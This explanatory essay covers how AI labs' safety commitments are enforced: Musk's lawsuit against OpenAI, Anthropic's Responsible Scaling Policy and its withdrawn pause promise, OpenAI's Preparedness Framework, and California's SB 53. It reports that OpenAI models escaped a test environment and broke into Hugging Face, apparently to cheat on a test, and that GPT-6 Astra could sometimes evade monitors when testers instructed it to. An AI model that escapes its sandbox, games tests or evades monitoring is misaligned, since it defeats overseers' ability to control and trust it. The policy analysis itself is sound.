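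By mid-August 2026 Musk had not filed the appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary, explains that a party can normally appeal only when the whole case ends, and this one continues. Musk and his AI company, xAI, also accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for instance by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition. The day after the verdict, Musk asked the judge to treat the charity claims as final so that he could appeal early, but she had not yet ruled. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute.

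Some reports of an appeal by xAI that month concern a different lawsuit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

### Suing before AGI arrives, or after

Limitation periods are awkward for promises about AGI, because a lab can weaken a promise many years before it falls due. Suppose that in 2020 Larkfield, the imaginary chemistry lab, promises a donor that a charity will control any system able to do an expert chemist's work. In 2022 it moves all its patents and staff from the charity to a company, and in 2030 the company builds and sells such a system. If the donor sues in 2022, Larkfield can reply that the system doesn't exist and she has lost nothing. If she waits until 2030, it can reply that the transfer broke the promise, that she read about it at the time, and that the three-year limitation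 period ended in 2025.

She might still win in 2030 by arguing that selling the system was a separate breach with its own deadline. But the charity would no longer have the patents or the staff, so a court would find it much harder to give her what Larkfield promised. She would do better with a term requiring Larkfield to notify her before any such transfer and letting her block it. The attorneys general got a similar commitment from OpenAI in 2025, requiring advance notice of certain changes, but Musk had no such term in 2019.

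Deciding when to sue is even harder when the change is gradual. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in several steps over about four years. A donor who sued at the first step would have looked unreasonable, but waiting until the last step risked suing too late.

### Rivals as enforcers

Musk's business interests also made him an awkward person to enforce a promise made to humanity. He founded xAI, a competitor, in 2023, the year before he sued, and in early 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI describes the litigation as part of a campaign to slow it down. Musk would not have profited directly from damages sent to the nonprofit, but removing OpenAI's two top executives would still have helped xAI.

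Musk's claim could be valid even though he runs a rival company, and few other people could have brought it. An ordinary donor could not have paid for years of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, and might have had no emails from the founders to rely on. But a rival's motives are easy to attack in front of a jury, and a rival is more exposed to defences such as unclean hands. A rival can also drop a good claim for commercial reasons. If the mediation succeeds, Musk could give up his appeal in exchange for concessions that help xAI but not the nonprofit. An attorney general would at least have to justify such a deal to the public.

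### What came out in court

The case did more for public knowledge than for enforcement. Musk's claims survived long enough for him to demand internal documents, which both sides used at trial. This made public the 2019 Microsoft contract and much of what outsiders know about Microsoft's profit cap and its role in choosing OpenAI's directors, none of which OpenAI had published itself.

Litigation is a haphazard way to learn how a lab is governed, because each side picks the documents that help it, as the dispute over Brockman's notes shows. The judge let the parties keep some material sealed, and most of the evidence came out after the decisions it concerned. The attorneys general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, about six months before the witnesses testified, although they could have demanded many of the same documents.

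## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, which was to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind them. The company, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, had made the promise in 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first of the safety frameworks that most leading labs now publish. Musk could base his lawsuit on his donations, but hardly anyone had grounds to sue over Anthropic's withdrawal, because the RSP was a voluntary policy that the company had written for itself.

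### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the baseline, ASL-2, included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting model weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers trying to misuse a model or steal it. A model that reached a stated capability threshold, such as being able to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, needed the next level of safeguards.

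Anthropic used tests to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. It originally promised to run them each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. The tests were also supposed to leave a sixfold margin. If a model with 100 units of effective compute passed, its successors should stay below the threshold until about 600 units, and Anthropic would test again at 400.

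Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reads this as a commitment to pause deployment as well as development.

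This trigger was much easier to apply than "comes close to building AGI", because Anthropic had committed to specific tests, a schedule and a consequence. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and could change the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can go ahead. They also propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of the directors. The Trust can object to an amendment but not veto it.

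In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. In a public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies volunteer such details, but Anthropic also relaxed the rules it had broken. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, because it thought the science of testing was too immature for precise ones.

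Anthropic also removed an automatic trigger at the same time. Until then, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. After the change, such a model would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that these abilities, at the level it originally had in mind, did not call for ASL-3. That may well be right, but the change, like most of those made that October, gave the company more discretion.

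### Claude Opus 4 and the activation of ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. This is the clearest case of a lab acting on a safety trigger. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the safeguards. It applied them because it couldn't show that the model was well below the threshold, which was enough under the policy.

Anthropic was concerned that Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that someone might try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the interview. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because its tests of that model raised less concern.

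To meet the standard, Anthropic added classifiers, AI systems that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Afterward, more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Some users can get access without these restrictions. Anthropic also limited outbound traffic from its systems, as Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Because model weights are very large files, this limit means a thief would need much longer to copy them out.

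Anthropic did not have to pause, because it had started preparing the safeguards early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model hadn't needed them but that the company expected a future one might. This is how the policy was supposed to work, since the prospect of a pause gave staff a reason to have the safeguards ready. But this case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model for months if the safeguards had been late.

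Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed how much revenue the safeguards cost it. Some customers with legitimate questions about dangerous biology presumably had to seek an exemption or use another company's model, and screening every conversation takes computing power. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer, questioned Anthropic's commitment to safety, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, answered with a list of costly choices that included very aggressive biology filtering. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that these choices came at substantial cost, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

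On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded the hardest case, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's control. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It reasoned that the bioweapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the model's weights.

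The reasoning is sensible, but the timing is awkward. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's security already met the old standard, in which case it had no need to change the standard that week, or whether Anthropic satisfied the requirement partly by changing it.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would warn of the next threshold. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, seven weeks before it released Opus 4. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. But that policy did not contain the detailed warning tests. Anthropic didn't highlight the change in the main version history on its website, though it did in a marked-up PDF on the same page.

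### The 2026 rewrite

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below the next threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

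Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced a completely rewritten policy, version 3.0. The company must have been working on it for some time, so the February finding probably didn't cause the rewrite. Still, Anthropic gave up the automatic pause just as it was becoming harder to argue that its models were safely below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The table compares that version with the current one.

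| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay in two scenarios, and may choose to in others |
| Rivals | The commitment applies whatever they do, by Anthropic's account | Both promises to delay depend on what they do |
| Safeguards | Specific standards for each capability threshold | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations that Anthropic won't commit to following alone |
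| Outside review | Experts give input on assessments | A reviewer must assess the full report if it covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version |

The two promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

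Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to build highly capable models. Two of the rivals have excellent safeguards and the third has almost none. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and one of its rivals is unsafe.

OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing if a safety-conscious competitor came close to AGI. By contrast, under Anthropic's policy, a close competitor usually removes the obligation to delay. The obligation returns only if every competitor at the frontier is careful.

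### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others train and release models with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

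This is a good argument against pausing in some circumstances, but a weaker one for dropping the commitment in February 2026, because Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It could have kept the pause as the default and let the board and the Trust approve an exception if one became necessary.

If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report that makes the case. This is probably the strongest check in the new policy, but the executives who want to go ahead also oversee the drafting of the report, and they can avoid the extra approval by relying on a different argument.

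Critics object most to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. He adds that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The criticism is fair. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, but a reader in 2023 would have expected the details of the tests to change, not the promise to stop if safeguards weren't ready.

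Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, compares the policy's history with the company's value. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, 12 days after closing a $30 billion funding round. The post doesn't claim that one caused the other, and the dates alone can't show it. But as the money at stake grew, Microsoft's attitude to the AGI clause changed in much the same way.

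The new policy does commit Anthropic to disclose much more. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and show the full text to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A public target may do more for safety than a pause that a company never expects to carry out, but missing a target has no automatic consequence.

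### The research threshold Anthropic has already met

The new policy soon faced a test on automated AI research, the capability most likely to make AI progress outpace safety work. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly one of the reasons.

Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally each improve threefold in a year, the total gain is ninefold, and at double the speed it is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic compares the current speed both with what it would expect without AI's help and with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much.

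Anthropic clarified the comparison on 8 July 2026. If progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI, but AI tools keep it at its former speed, then AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened. Under the July wording, this doesn't meet the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that AI and the factors slowing progress might continue to cancel each other out, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is reasonable, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

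In its August risk report, which covers models as of 15 July, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then examined the unredacted report and other internal data, which Anthropic shared soon after a deal to exchange safety tests with OpenAI had collapsed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

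*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In the policy's example, that would produce about a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold of 2. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the answer depended on judgment.

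On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic didn't specify which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and it told METR to leave some of its forecasts out of the published assessment.

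Relying on a forecast helps because evidence of acceleration arrives late. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. If the company had waited for proof, it might have applied its safeguards only after the models that needed them had done much of their work. But outsiders will find it very hard to challenge a forecast they can't see.

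Reaching the threshold didn't require Anthropic to pause. Its plans for that point include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' goals, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI can search for threats from employees and models. It will also publish its progress and have an outside expert review it. Anthropic had already finished some of this work, including a system for finding jailbreaks.

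The old policy would probably have required more. Since March 2025 it had included a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates the rate of scaling, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy such models without the required safeguards. That threshold isn't identical to the new one, and Anthropic might have had the safeguards ready, but it would have had to show this before continuing. Anthropic withdrew that obligation less than nine months before it declared the new threshold met.

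### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake by then. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, about 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On 19 November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. By Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that any slowdown had to include the whole industry and that the company would lose to rivals if it didn't get AI to improve AI.

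Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down on its own. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. It had previously delayed Mythos, its most capable line of models, and pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model.

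Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to develop better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as recommending 60 to 90 days for the industry, but he argued that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The wait slows a process that Anthropic had told investors its business depended on.

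The company used the time for safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

The policy required none of these delays. It would require one only if Anthropic had clear evidence that it was ahead of its competitors, or strong evidence that all its closest competitors had adequate safeguards. Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he has not suggested that they all have adequate safeguards. The release pause comes closest to being required, since Anthropic promises to keep its protections against misuse at least as strong as ASL-3. But it doesn't promise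 to withhold every new model while it improves those protections.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay and presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic therefore did more than it had promised, which is good evidence that its leaders take the danger seriously. But they could end the measures as freely as they started them, so the measures don't provide evidence that the policy binds them.

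The training delay may also postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic can keep improving its methods and start the delayed run with better ones, and its competitors haven't stopped. The extra security work may be the larger benefit.

Amodei called the delays costly but gave no figure. Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion every six weeks at its third-quarter rate, but it can keep selling its existing models during a delay, so it loses only the revenue the new model would have added. If that were a tenth of the $7.8 billion, a six-week delay would cost about $800 million. Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, although they had fallen below the $83 offering price the week before.

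Some critics wanted much more, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he responds that laws are better than blog posts and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough, and wants regulators to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to what Anthropic used to promise on its own.

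His essay also contains a new version of the pause promise. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The trigger is now a change of mind by Anthropic's leaders, with no test or deadline. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or why he would notice if he were wrong. The old tests were imperfect, but they could produce results that Anthropic's leaders didn't want.

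### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be the body best placed to make Anthropic's leaders stop if they were reluctant. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created it because the directors of a public benefit corporation don't answer directly to the public. Its five trustees have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold no shares directly in the company and elect a majority of its board.

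Under the RSP, Anthropic gave the Trust the right in April 2026 to demand an outside review of any risk report, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals also need the Trust's approval. But the trustees can't order a pause. They would have to replace enough directors with people willing to impose one, which could take too long if a dangerous model were about to be deployed.

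The listing documents give the founders more power than the trustees in most other matters. By Zvi's reading, the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and the Trust will take over only once enough founders have left. Until then, outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to abandon a costly delay or to keep a safety promise.

Zvi also concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. The need for that support offers some protection, because many employees joined Anthropic for its safety mission. But employees also own shares, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. If the trustees tried to stop a very profitable model, the founders and employees might both oppose them.

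There is little public evidence of how the Trust behaves in a dispute. Anthropic says the Trust selects directors and advises the company. The board was supposed to consult it before removing the pause commitment in February 2026, but no trustee appears to have objected in public. The trustees may have agreed with the change or argued against it privately. Zvi thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. That seems a fair description of its powers, although trustees could prove it wrong by replacing directors over a safety decision.

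## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the laws that make labs follow their own rules

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but OpenAI still has a written instruction to stop development in some circumstances. It is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI companies that break their own published safety frameworks.

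### The thresholds and who applies them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each of three categories of dangerous capability. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

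| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological one |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
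| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model with strong security. For biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself pursues harmful actions, if it uses the model widely inside the company. At the Critical level, whatever the category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified any when it wrote the framework.

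The speed test for self-improvement would trigger late. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would make 20 months' worth of progress, measured at the 2024 rate, before meeting it. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical online post, points out that OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold increase in speed, while Anthropic's is a doubling. The post also objects that OpenAI certifies the result itself and never defines a "generational" improvement. It proposes a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months, with an independent body running the test. This threshold would be easier to check, although an AI that handles long tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research by any particular amount.

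OpenAI's management controls most of the process. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members and makes the final decision. He can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them. The finding that a model has crossed a threshold rests partly on test scores and partly on "holistic judgment". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical post, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI never specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

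### What changed in April 2025

Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, under the earlier version, OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It can now release a model rated High once it has adequate safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds because OpenAI had previously judged models partly by repeating the capability tests with safeguards in place. It later considered this method flawed, since a model can keep a dangerous ability that its safeguards only hide.

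OpenAI also stopped testing models for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that its recent models had already reached "medium" in that category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that usage rules and monitoring could deal with it. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the decision was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern in which companies drop a risk just as their models approach it.

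The most disputed addition lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information showing that they are.

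Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the provision pointed to a race to the bottom, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said such a race was speeding up. The conditions partly address their concern. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and a careless rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could go down to 60% and still be more protective. A third lab with the same rule could also fall to just above 40%, but no lab with the rule could go below the careless one. The rule therefore limits how far these labs can lower their safeguards, which is good, but the least careful company determines that limit.

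The condition on overall risk should prevent most of that fall. If OpenAI's model is more capable than the rival's, weakening its safeguards would give attackers something they couldn't get from the rival's model. But OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. It does not appear to have announced any use of the provision, and using it in secret would break the framework.

### From High to Critical

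OpenAI has released several models that it treated as High. In 2025, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, it treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. It applied the same safeguards to GPT-5-Codex, a version built for programming. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model's predecessor had not reached that level. In March, OpenAI extended the cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model.

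For users, a High finding mostly meant more refusals and closer monitoring. OpenAI trained models to decline dangerous requests, added classifiers to block what got through, and looked for abuse afterwards. It also gave trusted security researchers some help that it refused anonymous users.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra was a test of the stricter instruction. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said OpenAI could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, but let other work on the model continue. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached Critical. In one assessment, the model had chained together previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer running it.

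A security incident also contributed to that summer's delays, alongside the threshold. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the incident and the threshold, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

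Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. The framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards, but OpenAI halted only some development. It could argue that its August security requirements were those safeguards, so work that met them could continue, and that it did not definitely place Astra at Critical until September. Both arguments are plausible, but OpenAI wrote the requirements in the same days it needed them. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it was still planning the update, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

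OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It initially limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to try, and monitoring was one of the main safeguards that justified the release.

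Even so, the Astra case is good evidence that a safety trigger can slow a lab down. OpenAI acted on a suspicion and delayed work on its most valuable new product. But the delay was short, and management decided when to end it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the complaint as a possible first test of California's law.

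The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. The safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for cyber capability. In the risk column, OpenAI explains that such a model could escape the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were therefore necessary only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report.

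The Midas Project has the better reading. The column that lists the requirements contains no exception for models without autonomy. OpenAI's reading does fit the purpose of the rule, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape. But the framework already let a developer make that argument in a formal safeguards report, where showing that a model was too limited to cause severe harm by itself would count towards meeting the requirement. OpenAI would have struggled to prove this, because it acknowledged having no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for working autonomously.

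The complaint has a gap too, since the release itself doesn't prove a breach. The requirement applies to widespread use inside OpenAI, not to public release. OpenAI's engineers presumably used their best coding model heavily, but an investigator would have to establish that.

California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action appears to have followed. Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer, thought the framework was unambiguous and that OpenAI should have admitted the lapse or changed the rule before the release.

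### How a statute changes the promise

The complaint is based on SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they comply. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that companies generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the penalty depends on its severity, up to $1 million per violation.

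SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to break its published safety rules but lets the company choose those rules. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary chemistry lab, publishes a rule against selling any system that scores above 80% on a chemistry test. If it sells one that scores 85%, the state can fine it. If it first raises the limit to 90% and explains why, it probably hasn't violated the law. A cautious lawyer would advise Larkfield to start with a vaguer rule. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he said the law sets a very low floor.

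OpenAI has since separated its legal promises from its more ambitious ones. On 28 May 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The new document states that it, rather than the Preparedness Framework, is the framework SB 53 requires. It repeats much of the Preparedness Framework's description of dangerous cyber and biological abilities, but not the instruction to halt development at Critical. OpenAI promises instead not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels. The new document also omits the specific rule on misalignment safeguards that the Midas Project had cited, so a similar complaint would now be harder to bring under SB 53.

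OpenAI had a legitimate reason for this. It says the Preparedness Framework is for practices that go beyond the law, and companies might stop publishing such practices if every sentence could lead to a fine. But OpenAI's strongest promise is now mostly voluntary again, and readers have to know which of two overlapping documents the state can enforce.

The legal document adds coverage of harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped in 2025, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. OpenAI also promises to publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days. A similar promise would have made it harder for Anthropic to drop a commitment without explanation, as it did in 2025.

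New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits from 2028. The audits address a weakness of the other two laws, since a regulator can't easily tell from outside whether a lab has followed its framework. In the Codex case, for example, an auditor could have asked how widely OpenAI's staff used the model. But an auditor can only check a company against its own rules, so auditors will find few violations if the framework is vague.

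### A fine worth eight minutes

California's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny compared with a leading lab's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is $1 million every eight minutes or just under. OpenAI expected about $36 billion for the year, or $1 million around every 15 minutes.

A fine this small won't deter a company that cares only about money. If releasing a model one day early raised Anthropic's revenue that day by 1%, the company would gain $1.8 million. Several violations would bring several fines, however, and a lawsuit could do more damage than the penalty. The state could demand internal documents, and customers and investors would learn that the lab had broken its commitments. These consequences are probably the law's main deterrent, but they depend on the attorney general's willingness to sue.

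California does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 yet. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which suggests that his office lacked some of the skills it needed.

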